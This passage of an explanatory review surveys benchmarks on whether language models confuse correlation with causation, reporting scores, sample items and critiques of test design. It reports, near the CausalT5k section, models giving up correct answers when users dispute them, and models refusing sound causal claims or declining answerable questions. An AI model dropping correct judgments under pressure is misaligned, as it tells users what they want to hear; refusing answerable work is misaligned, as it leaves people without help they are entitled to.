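Sgouritsa and colleagues tried to help models without training them. Their method, PC-SubQ, splits the PC algorithm into seven questions and adds an eighth about the hypothesis. Each question comes with a few worked examples. The model usually receives the answers to earlier questions without the reasoning, which keeps the prompt short.

They tested five models from 2023 and 2024: Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Ultra 1.0, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. All five got higher F1 scores with PC-SubQ than with any of five ordinary prompting methods, one of which told the model to apply the PC algorithm without breaking it into questions. PaLM 2's gain was the most striking, from an F1 score of 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64 with PC-SubQ. Its accuracy of 88.7% was only slightly above the roughly 85% it would have got by always answering "invalid".

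PaLM 2's score did not fall when the letters in the instructions and worked examples differed from those in the test items, and it fell only slightly when the wording differed. This is a milder test than the one the fine-tuned models failed, because PaLM 2 had never trained on thousands of items with the same letters. It also correctly answered two questions with everyday content, including one about paracetamol and empathy, although all the worked examples used letters.

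It is doubtful that this counts as applying the principle, because the prompts contain so much of it. One worked example for the last question has a line between A and B with no arrow, and it marks the hypothesis that A directly affects B as false because the direction is unsettled. The example already applies the maxim about correlation and causation, so a model can imitate it without having thought of the maxim itself.

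PC-SubQ shows that these models could carry out much of a causal procedure that someone else had chosen. This is useful to a researcher who knows which procedure to ask for, but the person who most needs help with a correlation usually doesn't know which one to request. The gains don't show that the models already knew the principle, because eight questions with worked solutions give a model far more information than a reminder does.

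Longer deductions remained a problem. PaLM 2's accuracy was close to 100% on items with two to four variables, nearly all of which are invalid, but dropped on items with five or six. Sometimes it recovered the right graph and then made a mistake in the last step. In one case it read a line without an arrow as an arrow, in effect treating a correlation as a cause.

### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

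Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave the same test to reasoning models. One version used a single prompt that named the PC algorithm and listed its main steps. The other split the work into four prompts, and a program passed each result to the next prompt.

| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts | Accepted hypotheses that were valid, one prompt | Accepted hypotheses that were valid, four prompts |
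|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 48.6 | 65.3 | 34% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 64.6 | 79.8 | 53% | 73% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 | 70% | 91% |

With one prompt, o3-mini more than doubled GPT-4's score from two years earlier. No one had fine-tuned it on Corr2Cause for the experiment, although the benchmark had been public since 2023 and could have been in its training data. The last two columns are the most relevant to the rooster test, because accepting an invalid hypothesis means drawing a causal conclusion that the correlations do not support. With one prompt, 30% of the hypotheses that o3-mini accepted were invalid. With four prompts, the share fell to 9%.

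The four-prompt version also shows where the models make mistakes. Both o3-mini and the full DeepSeek-R1 were essentially perfect at removing lines and finding colliders (F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.99). o3-mini's score fell to 0.95 after it gave directions to the remaining lines, and to 0.84 after it decided whether the hypothesis holds in every graph that fits. Some of the later errors come from earlier ones, but the lowest score is on the last step, which requires a model to check whether another causal explanation would fit the same correlations.

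The smaller DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning suggests why reasoning models do better. The researchers took about 100 items on which Llama 3.3, the ordinary model it was built from, made at least one mistake in removing lines. The reasoning model made none. It rechecked its decisions, often with words like "wait", and took 66 small steps on average. Llama 3.3 tended to keep a line if the premise gave only a few independence statements about the pair it joined, although one is enough to remove the line.

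That is hard to explain as recall of stated facts, but it doesn't show that the models can apply the principle without instructions. Both versions of the prompt told the model what to do, and Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not rename the variables or reword the hypotheses. Someone would have to give a reasoning model only the premise and hypothesis, in several wordings, to find out how much of the improvement remains.

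### CLadder and the three rungs

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can work out which causal graph fits a set of correlations. *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the model the causal graph and some probabilities, then poses a yes-or-no question from one of the three rungs of the ladder of causation. Of its more than 10,000 questions, some have familiar content, some contradict common sense (smoking affects the shape of one's ears), and some use invented words like "zory" and "qixy".

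One question describes a disease to which half of all people are vulnerable. Vulnerability affects both who gets vaccinated and who dies. Among vulnerable people, 4% of the vaccinated and 7% of the unvaccinated die. Among strong people, 1% of the vaccinated and 5.8% of the unvaccinated die. Overall, 5% of vaccinated people and 4.5% of unvaccinated people die. The question is whether vaccination makes death more likely.

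The overall figures suggest that it does, but vulnerability is a confounder. The solver should therefore compare people within each group and weight the groups by their size:

0.5 × (0.04 − 0.07) + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.058) = −0.039

Vaccination lowers the death rate by 3.9 percentage points, so the answer is "no". But the published numbers contain a mistake. If 4% of vaccinated people in one group and 1% in the other die, the overall rate among vaccinated people cannot be 5%. No mixture of the two groups could make the vaccinated die more often overall, because their highest death rate (4%) is below the lowest rate among the unvaccinated (5.8%). Following the formula does not reveal this mistake.

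Okumura describes CLadder as a closed environment because the question supplies everything the solver needs. CLadder can show whether a model does a causal calculation correctly, but not whether the model would account for vulnerability if the question left it out.

In 2023, GPT-4 got 62% of the questions right, where guessing would give 50%. A prompt that led it through the calculation, from extracting the graph to putting in the numbers, raised this to 70.4%. In October 2026, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and tested newer models. Averaging their results over the question types on each rung gives these accuracies:

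| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | 81% | 67% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 74% | 92% | 77% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 96% | 95% | 92% | 94.7% |
| Random forest | 93% | 95% | 72% | 86.8% |

If each rung were harder for models than the one before, the scores should fall from left to right. Only GPT-5.5 with reasoning shows that pattern, and only slightly. The scores depend somewhat on how the questions are grouped. Clarke and colleagues put questions about a treatment's effect on the people who received it on the second rung, while Jin and colleagues put them on the third. Moving them back to the third rung would change GPT-5.5's scores with reasoning to 99% for intervention and 91% for counterfactuals.

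Whether the content is familiar now makes little difference to accuracy. On the original CLadder questions, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on those with invented words and 95.2% on those that contradicted common sense, compared with 94.2% and 94.5% on two sets of ordinary questions. GPT-4o did far worse on stories that contradicted common knowledge, though those were a different kind of problem.

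### Whether high scores on CLadder show causal reasoning

The last row of the table is the reason to be careful, because a random forest got 87% of the questions right without representing a causal graph. A random forest is a simple statistical program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Clarke and colleagues trained this one on superficial features of the questions, such as their length, certain phrases and whether the first probability is larger than the second.

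It could do so because the program that writes CLadder's questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about the effect of a treatment give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. This is a serious flaw for the rooster test, because a solver who mistakes association for causation will get nearly all such questions right.

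Clarke and colleagues conclude that the newer models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned these patterns. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the questions lacked probabilities needed for the calculation. GPT-5.2 was also oddly sensitive to wording. It answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

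This evidence is enough to show that a high CLadder score proves little, but it is weaker evidence that models rely on memorised patterns. The right answer to a question without a graph is "cannot tell", but the format allows only yes or no. A model may then reasonably assume a common kind of graph, and it can still make an informed guess when a question is missing one number, so there was no reason to expect accuracy to fall to 50%.

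Two results in the same study also count against the explanation. On counterfactual questions that describe rules that always hold, like the orders in the firing squad story, the random forest was at chance (48.6%), while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. GPT-5.5 was therefore not relying on the features that the random forest used.

The other result is about collider questions, which report a correlation between two causes among cases selected by their common effect and ask whether one cause affects the other. The correct answer is always no, so this is the easiest pattern in CLadder to learn, and the random forest got every such question right. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% and GPT-5.2 only 58.6%. Models that had learned CLadder's patterns should have done best on these questions. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2 often mistook a correlation produced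 by selection for a causal effect, which is a clear failure of the rooster test by recent models.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a test of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the commercial models' success on CLadder does not generalize. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ greatly on most reasoning tasks, and it would be strange if they were equally bad at these questions. The prompts, which asked for one-word answers, or the answer key may be partly responsible.

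### Questions with misleading information

Real problems seldom come with a correct graph and clean numbers. In *NoisyCausal*, Xu and Fu (2026) wrote 10,617 questions based on causal graphs with three to seven variables and modified them in six ways. They changed some values, hid others, swapped the values of a cause and its effect, added irrelevant variables, introduced hidden confounders, or altered the question so that it contradicted the causal model.

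GPT-4 correctly answered 62.8% of the undisturbed questions, 56.3% of those with irrelevant variables and 54.0% of those with hidden confounders. In another experiment, Xu and Fu kept the causal model the same but added a false popular belief, for example that many people think taking medicine increases the chance of infection. This lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 62.8% to 56.7%.

The researchers' own method has a language model extract the variables and draw a causal graph before it answers. Its accuracy was 80.7% on undisturbed questions and 73.5% on questions with hidden confounders. When the researchers supplied the correct graph, accuracy on a sample of 1,000 questions was 85.0%. Leaving out one arrow lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, adding a false arrow lowered it by 8.2, and reversing an arrow, which swaps cause and effect, lowered it by 11.8.

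The hidden confounders make NoisyCausal a useful complement to Corr2Cause, but some of its questions may be unfair. The correct answers come from the original causal model, even when the disturbance has changed the values given to the language model, so the language model can be marked wrong for relying on those values. The paper is from 2026, but the models it compares (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA and Alpaca) date from 2023 or earlier, so its scores are also out of date.

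### CausalT5k and "rung collapse"

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 5,147 short cases from fields such as medicine, history and sport. Each case tells a story and makes a causal claim about it. Some claims rest on a sound design, such as a randomised trial. Other cases contain a trap, as when players who use a certain brand of golf ball have better scores but are also more experienced.

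The researchers use "rung collapse" for answering a question about an intervention with evidence that only supports an association. They measured it on 1,360 cases in which the association makes a false causal claim tempting:

| Model | False causal claims accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
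| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5% |

They conclude that larger and better models collapse less often but still do so. A companion paper, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026), argues that a model that gets such cases right must be reasoning about interventions, because the associational answer is always wrong. That doesn't follow, because the correct answer to all 1,360 cases is "no", and a model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score without reading the stories.

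Another of the study's experiments shows that this danger is real. On 100 cases balanced between sound designs and traps, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the false claims but accepted only 40% of the true ones. In one case, it did not accept that striking a match had caused it to light, because oxygen was also necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every false claim and accepted 60% of the true ones. GPT-5.2 also rejected every false claim and accepted 90% of the true ones.

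Some of the remaining "collapses" may also be defensible answers. All six models agreed that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s. This is an error under the answer key because the story does not compare what happened with what other policies would have done. But economists have independent reasons to think that printing money causes inflation, and a model that relies on those reasons is not inferring causation from a correlation. Of the 42 cases in which at least four of the six models were marked wrong, 33 were about history.

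On another set of 1,000 cases, five models identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases. In about half of all cases, they identified it but still did not give the answer it called for. When GPT-4o judged whether chocolate consumption raises a country's number of Nobel laureates, it noted that wealth drives both, then concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship". This is what one would expect if models have learned the principle but do not reliably apply it.

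The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named a flaw without acting on it in 55.2% of these cases, but accepted only 1.5% of the false claims in the set of 1,360. Both sets consist of traps about interventions, so the large difference suggests that the rates depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose and how they scored the final answer.

Models also abandoned correct answers when challenged. In a test of 304 cases by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. Its initial accuracy shows that it could identify the traps in the cases, but it often gave up correct conclusions when the user disputed them.

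### Which tests are still difficult

CLadder is largely solved, at least by GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and its patterns make it a poor test for future models. Recognising the traps in CausalT5k is also nearly solved, but several of the models Geng and colleagues tested had trouble accepting sound causal claims and keeping to a correct answer under pressure.

By mid-2025, a model given the algorithm in stages came close to solving Corr2Cause, but one given everything in a single prompt fell well short. Those experiments used models from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The NoisyCausal scores are too old to show whether that benchmark is still hard, and the CounterBench results need an explanation before anyone can treat them as a limit on what models can do.

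## Whether models judge causes correctly from raw data

Questions in Corr2Cause and CLadder give the model the correlations between variables or the probabilities of outcomes. With raw data, such as a list of patients or a spreadsheet, the model has to work out whether two variables are correlated before it can judge why. The simplest case is a data set in which they are not correlated.

### A pill that makes no difference

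Psychologists use the contingency judgment task to study how people come to believe in useless remedies. A participant sees the records of 20 to 100 patients, usually one at a time. Each patient did or did not take a pill, and did or did not recover. The participant then rates how well the pill works. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave the task to three language models. They illustrate the data with this table:

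| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

The probability of recovery is 0.40 with the pill (40 of 100 people) and 0.40 without it, so the contingency ΔP is zero. The usual mistake is to look only at the top row and conclude that the pill works because some people who took it got better.

The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios with a ΔP of zero, each a plain list of 20 to 100 patients. The scenarios covered 100 pairs of treatments and illnesses. Some pairs were established (paracetamol for fever), some came from alternative medicine (acupuncture for back pain), some had only letters for names, and some were invented (the medicine "Glimber" for the disorder "Drizzlemorn"). The researchers told the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and to rate the treatment with only a number, from 0 (not effective) through 50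 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). By the usual standard for this task, the only correct answer is 0.

| Model | Mean rating | Correct zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.74 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.54 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.07 | 20.5% |

The models rated drugs with invented names at least as highly as familiar ones, so they were not simply recalling a drug's good reputation. Carro and colleagues conclude that models reproduce causal language without understanding it.

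The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. All three models date from 2024, and the prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so none of them could reason step by step. A model had to tally up to 100 records without writing anything down, and a counting mistake would look the same as a mistake about causes.

The scale also allows errors in only one direction. It has no ratings for a harmful drug, so 0 is the lowest possible answer and any uncertainty raises the average. The researchers acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both had a median rating of exactly 50, which could be a way of expressing doubt, although the prompt defined 50 as "quite effective".

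Another weakness is that no scenario described a drug that worked, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that follows the evidence but uses the scale badly from one that ignores the evidence. The first might rate useless drugs at 40 and good ones at 95, while the second might rate both at 40. A model may also have taken "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which would give 40 for the table above.

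The share of correct zeros is uncertain. An earlier paper with the same main title (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) reports a single run of the same task at the models' default settings. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0 in 12.1% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.5%, but GPT-4o-mini still never did.

Neither paper tested people on the same lists, so neither shows that models do worse than people. People make this mistake too, and *Instruction on the scientific method provides (some) protection against illusions of causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) reports that teaching reduces it only partly. But people in such experiments usually have to remember the patients, whereas the models were given the whole list at once.

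### Whether zero is the right answer

In the one scenario that Carro and colleagues print in full, 26 patients took the medicine and six did not, and half of each group recovered. (Their summary gives a recovery rate of 80% for both groups, but ΔP is zero either way.) With only six untreated patients, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates runs from roughly −44 to +44 percentage points, so the medicine could help, harm or have no effect. Even with 200 patients, as in the table above, the margin is about 14 points on each side.

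The prompt also gives no reason why some patients took the medicine. If doctors gave it to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it works. By the standard of the rooster's table, the best answer to the causal question is "cannot tell", which a scale from 0 to 100 does not allow. A model that has to choose a number should still choose a low one, because nothing in the data favours the medicine, so an average of 75 is clearly wrong on any reading of the prompt.

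### Simpson's paradox with numbers

A confounder can do more than hide an effect. In Simpson's paradox, an association in the whole data set reverses within every subgroup. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested models on simulated data of this kind, in which a patient's age affects both who gets a drug and who recovers. The following counts are invented, but they have the same structure:

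| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Old patients | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All patients | 62 of 100 (62%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

Patients who took the drug had a recovery rate 14 percentage points higher overall than those who didn't, but 10 points lower among both the young and the old. The drug looks good overall because most of the patients who took it were young, and young patients tend to recover whether or not they take it.

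If age is the only confounder, the calculation is the same as in CLadder's vaccination question, with each age group making up half of the patients:

0.5 × (0.70 − 0.80) + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.10

The drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points.

The pill with a ΔP of zero could have an effect that is hidden in the same way. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients who took it were severely ill, compared with 20 of the 100 who didn't. Of the severely ill, 28 of 80 recovered with the pill (35%) and 4 of 20 without it (20%). Of the mildly ill, 12 of 20 recovered with it (60%) and 36 of 80 without it (45%). The pill raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points in both groups, even though 40 of 100 patients recovered overall with or without it.

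Du and colleagues point out that the subgroup results should be trusted over the total only if the variable that defines the subgroups is a confounder. Suppose instead that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and that the two rows are patients with low and high blood pressure a week later. The drug now helps partly by changing blood pressure, so splitting the patients by blood pressure removes that benefit from the comparison, and the overall gain of 14 points is the correct effect. As with the rooster and the switch, the counts are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which answer is right.

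### What happens when the hints disappear

CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, has 15 challenges. One is Simpson's paradox, and others involve colliders, mediators, the direction of cause and effect, and whether a result applies to a different population. The researchers generated the data from structural causal models, so they knew the true effects. Each challenge has five data sets with more than 500 rows each.

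Every question comes in five versions. In the easiest version for Simpson's paradox, the model is told what the confounder is, instructed to adjust for it and asked whether the paradox is present. In the hardest, the model is asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Under direct prompting, a model reads the rows as text and answers, while under code-assisted prompting it writes a program to analyse the data and then interprets the results. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of requirements. For full marks on Simpson's paradox, a model had to name the confounder, describe the effect in each subgroup and explain that the overall figure is misleading. Three doctoral students in statistics graded 150 answers by hand, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

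The table gives the percentage of available points for six of the ten models:

| Model | Direct, average | Direct, most hints | Direct, no hints | Code, average | Code, most hints | Code, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 60.7 | 17.8 | 43.0 | 56.7 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 46.4 | 16.4 | 36.1 | 55.6 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 40.3 | 8.3 | 29.4 | 39.7 | 18.3 |
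| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 38.0 | 7.7 | 37.3 | 57.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 37.8 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4 | 20.0 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

Every model did much worse without hints. This does not necessarily mean that models know the principle but fail to use it reliably. Unlike Okumura's reminder, which added no facts, these hints reveal the confounder and the method, so a model that needs them may have lacked the knowledge to solve the problem alone. The hints also reveal the grading criteria. The easiest version includes a request for adjusted rates with confidence intervals, so a model given only the bare question may reach the right conclusion in a shorter answer that earns fewer points.

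Writing code helped the stronger models most with confounding and selection. GPT-4.1's score on those problems rose from 17.3% to 47.1%, and o4-mini's from 41.4% to 62.0%. This suggests that some of their failures under direct prompting came from trying to read hundreds of rows as text. Mistral-7B did worse with code because its programs often failed to run. When it could debug them, its score returned to about the earlier level.

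The problems closest to the rooster's table involve finding the direction of causation and handling uncertainty about the causal graph. No model earned more than 37% of the points on them, and code lowered o4-mini's score from 37.0% to 26.7%. The newest models in the study are from spring 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Names that contradict the numbers

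GPT-4 used its knowledge of what usually causes what to identify causes from variable names alone, but the same knowledge can mislead a model that is supposed to follow the data. Du and colleagues simulated data on a drink and people's health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. The drink improved health in one version of the data and harmed it in the other. They then named the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, without changing the data.

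GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whichever version of the data they received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, a result it could have achieved without using the data.

The recital view predicts that a model will follow familiar names when the numbers conflict with them, and GPT-4o and Gemini answered this way. Claude's answers fit neither the names nor the numbers. The test used a single invented scenario, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

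Du and colleagues also asked models whether real data on research grants in the Netherlands revealed a bias in favour of men, who had a higher overall success rate than women. Every model tested got this wrong, either by blaming gender directly or by appealing to Simpson's paradox. The data do not fit the paradox, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields. After a correction for the number of fields compared, no field showed statistical evidence of bias.

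The appeal to Simpson's paradox is the more interesting mistake, because a careful statistician would also consider that objection and would check it by counting the applications in each field. A model that raises it without counting has recognized a familiar kind of problem and repeated the standard answer.

### Choosing a research design

*Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced QRData, an early benchmark for data analysis. It has 411 questions, some of them causal, about tables of data. Some questions name the quantity to compute, such as the average treatment effect, so a model can infer from the wording that a correlation is not enough, a hint that real studies rarely provide.

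Acharya, Zhang and colleagues removed terms such as "average treatment effect" from the questions in *CauSciBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. One question instead asks how doctors' home visits affect infants' cognitive scores. The researchers also added data from published studies and simulations, bringing the total to more than 300 questions. A model has to choose a method and variables, write the code and interpret the result.

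One question is how education affects earnings, using a 1976 survey of young American men. Comparing men with more and less schooling would be unreliable, because ability or family background could affect both schooling and pay. The economist David Card, whose study the question is based on, instead used an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause and has no other connection with the outcome. His instrument was whether a man's county had a four-year college.

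Suppose, with invented numbers, that men from counties with a college had 0.5 more years of schooling on average and earned about 6.6% more. If the college affected pay only through schooling, and nothing else about those counties affected pay, the extra 0.5 years of schooling produced the 6.6%. A full year would produce 6.6/0.5, or about 13%. Card's estimate was 0.132 on a logarithmic scale. A model given the data has to identify the column for nearby colleges as an instrument, because the data set does not label it as one.

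On the data from published studies, OpenAI's models chose as follows:

| Model | Method (F1, in percent) | Treatment correct | Outcome correct | Control variables correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.9 | 83.9% | 92.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7% | 95.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0% | 94.7% | 51.9% |

The models usually understood which effect the question was about, but they had more trouble choosing a method that would isolate it. Acharya and colleagues report that models, especially the smaller ones, often fall back on ordinary regression. The public summary of *CauSciBench* describes this as defaulting to methods that capture correlation instead of causation. Regression can estimate a causal effect if it includes the right control variables, but the models chose these correctly only about half the time.

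GPT-5-mini's method score averaged 82% on both the textbook and the simulated questions, but 54% on the published studies. Real data sets have more variables and more complicated designs. Textbook examples may also appear in training data, along with the method used to solve them.

A model can lose points for choosing a reasonable design that differs from the published one. Nobody knows the true effect of schooling on pay, for example, so the answer key is the design that a particular researcher chose and defended.

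*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates the choice of design from the calculation more strictly. Its 174 questions come from published political science and from textbooks. Many require a regression discontinuity or a difference-in-differences design. The first compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won and narrowly lost an election. The second compares how an outcome changed in a treated group with how it changed in an untreated one.

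A leading language model named the right type of design in 81% of cases, but got every part of the design right in only 38%. Getting every part right required choosing enough controls to remove the confounding and none that would introduce a new bias. Controlling for blood pressure a week after taking the drug, for example, would introduce one. The standard is strict, since any wrong field makes the whole answer wrong, but a single bad control can reverse a conclusion.

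Developers can supply some of this knowledge from outside the model. *Causal AI Scientist* describes a program that guides a language model through a decision tree to choose a method, then tests the method's assumptions against the data and lets the model choose a different one. As with PC-SubQ, success would show that a model can follow a procedure, but not that it would have come up with one on its own.

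Sawarni and colleagues chose studies with a clear and defensible design. That makes sense for a test of data analysis, but it means "cannot tell" is never the correct answer on their benchmark.

### Questions that the data cannot answer

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) included questions that a model should decline to answer. They had to create these themselves because the effect was identifiable in 99.6% of the cases in the studies and benchmarks they drew on.

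Each problem in CausalDS starts with a hidden structural causal model, from which a program generates a table of data. A language model turns the causal graph into a story, and further checks compare the story with the graph. The story states which variables affect which, including any that nobody measured, so the data are annotated. The agent being tested, a language model that can write and run programs, has to decide whether the effect is identifiable and, if it is, estimate it from the table. Unlike agents that collect their own data, it can't run an experiment.

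Twelve agents each took two exams three times. One exam had 100 tasks modelled on real research, and the other was harder and had 200 tasks. The table gives results for eight of the agents on questions with a definite right answer, such as a yes or no or the sign of an effect. The "declining" columns cover the questions that cannot be answered from the data, plus any others that the agent wrongly declined to answer.

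| Model | Realistic exam, answerable | Realistic exam, declining | Hard exam, answerable | Hard exam, declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.9% | 99.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 60.4% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 81.8% | 67.2% |
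| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 87.7% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5% | 29.1% | 69.5% | 35.2% |

GPT-6 Astra almost always declined to answer questions that had no answer. Several other models correctly answered nearly every answerable question on the realistic exam but also answered about half of the unanswerable ones. That exam had only about 16 unanswerable questions, so each one changes that rate by about six percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the exam also understate its reasoning ability, because safety filters blocked some of its answers.

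### Why agents answer the unanswerable

The most common reasoning error in CausalDS was claiming that the data could reveal an effect when they could not. Most of these cases involved a mistake about instrumental variables that is subtler than confusing correlation with causation.

In one of the stories, farmers irrigate only if a subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion and permeable subsoil reduces it, but nobody has measured the permeability. An agent that knows Card's method will see that the subsidy can serve as an instrument.

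The instrument can show how irrigation affects the fields where the subsidy changes the farmer's decision, but the question is about the average effect over all fields. Fields with impermeable subsoil are never irrigated in this story, so no amount of data can show what irrigation would do to them, and the correct response is to decline to answer.

Of the 796 answers that wrongly claimed an effect was identifiable, 502 came from problems built around an instrument and another 243 from larger graphs that contained something like one. These answers were wrong because an effect on some fields is not an effect on all of them, but this is a much more advanced mistake than taking correlation for causation. Using an instrument on Card's data would earn full marks on *CauSciBench*. On the hard exam, ten of the twelve agents correctly declined more than 92% of the time in the only other type of problem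 that Leban and colleagues designed to be unanswerable.

Agents also made the opposite mistake, and refused to answer questions that the data could settle. This happened most often in problems like Pearl's example of smoking and tar, in which a hidden gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people smoke, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, and that cancer rates are as follows:

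| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 30% | 20% |
| Non-smokers | 20% | 10% |

Overall, 29% of smokers and 11% of non-smokers get cancer, a difference of 18 percentage points. On Pearl's assumptions, the part of this difference caused by smoking is smoking's effect on tar multiplied by tar's effect on cancer. Smoking raises the probability of tar by 80 points, and among people with the same smoking habits, tar raises the probability of cancer by 10 points. Smoking therefore raises the probability of cancer by 0.8 × 0.10, or 8 points, and the gene accounts for the other 10.

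On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of the questions with this structure that had a definite answer, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83.3%. The average for all twelve agents was 40.8%, and the score for Gemma 4 26B was 4.2%. Agents that failed typically noticed the hidden common cause and immediately concluded that the effect was unidentifiable. They applied the warning about confounders by reflex, without checking whether the other variables could be used to identify the effect.

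### Errors of method and errors of calculation

The benchmarks differ on which step gives models the most trouble. *CauSciBench* and *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, which test models on published studies, both found that the main difficulty was choosing the design. In CausalDS, Leban and colleagues attributed 52% of failures to data analysis, 43% to causal reasoning and 5% to problems with tools or running programs.

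The difference probably comes from what each benchmark supplies. The stories in *CausalDS* state the causal graph, and only three of 10,800 graded answers failed because the agent got the graph wrong. Leban and colleagues deliberately made the calculations difficult by replacing some variables with several noisy measurements and giving the true values for only a small share of the rows. A published data set comes with a description of its columns and how researchers collected it, but the model has to work out which variables might have affected which. The models also differ, since most of those in *CauSciBench* are from 2025 or earlier.

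Many of the failures in data analysis were also fairly mild. In 60% of them, the agent's estimate was within 25% of the true effect, but its confidence interval did not contain the true value. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra did best on questions with a definite answer but came fourth overall, largely because its intervals were poor. GLM 5.3 came first because it better estimated effects from noisy measurements.

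Errors of method can be hard to separate from errors of calculation. In one task, a confounder determined almost completely who received the treatment. Everyone received it in the half of the cases where the confounder was lowest, and nobody did in the tenth where it was highest. So few treated and untreated cases were comparable that an agent had to assume how the confounder affected the outcome. The true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it as 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on its first three attempts. Leban and colleagues count such misses as errors of data analysis, but the answer changed because of an assumption that the table could not confirm.

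## Whether models apply the principle when nobody asks about it

The agents in CausalDS were asked to decide whether the data could reveal an effect. Most people who bring research findings to a language model want something simpler, such as a headline, a summary or a recommendation. The model then has to recognize without prompting that the evidence is only correlational, often when a causal sentence would be shorter and livelier.

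Okumura's study gave models business cases in which a correlation might not be causal. In one, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. The models gave advice but rarely raised such objections until a follow-up message mentioned causal relationships.

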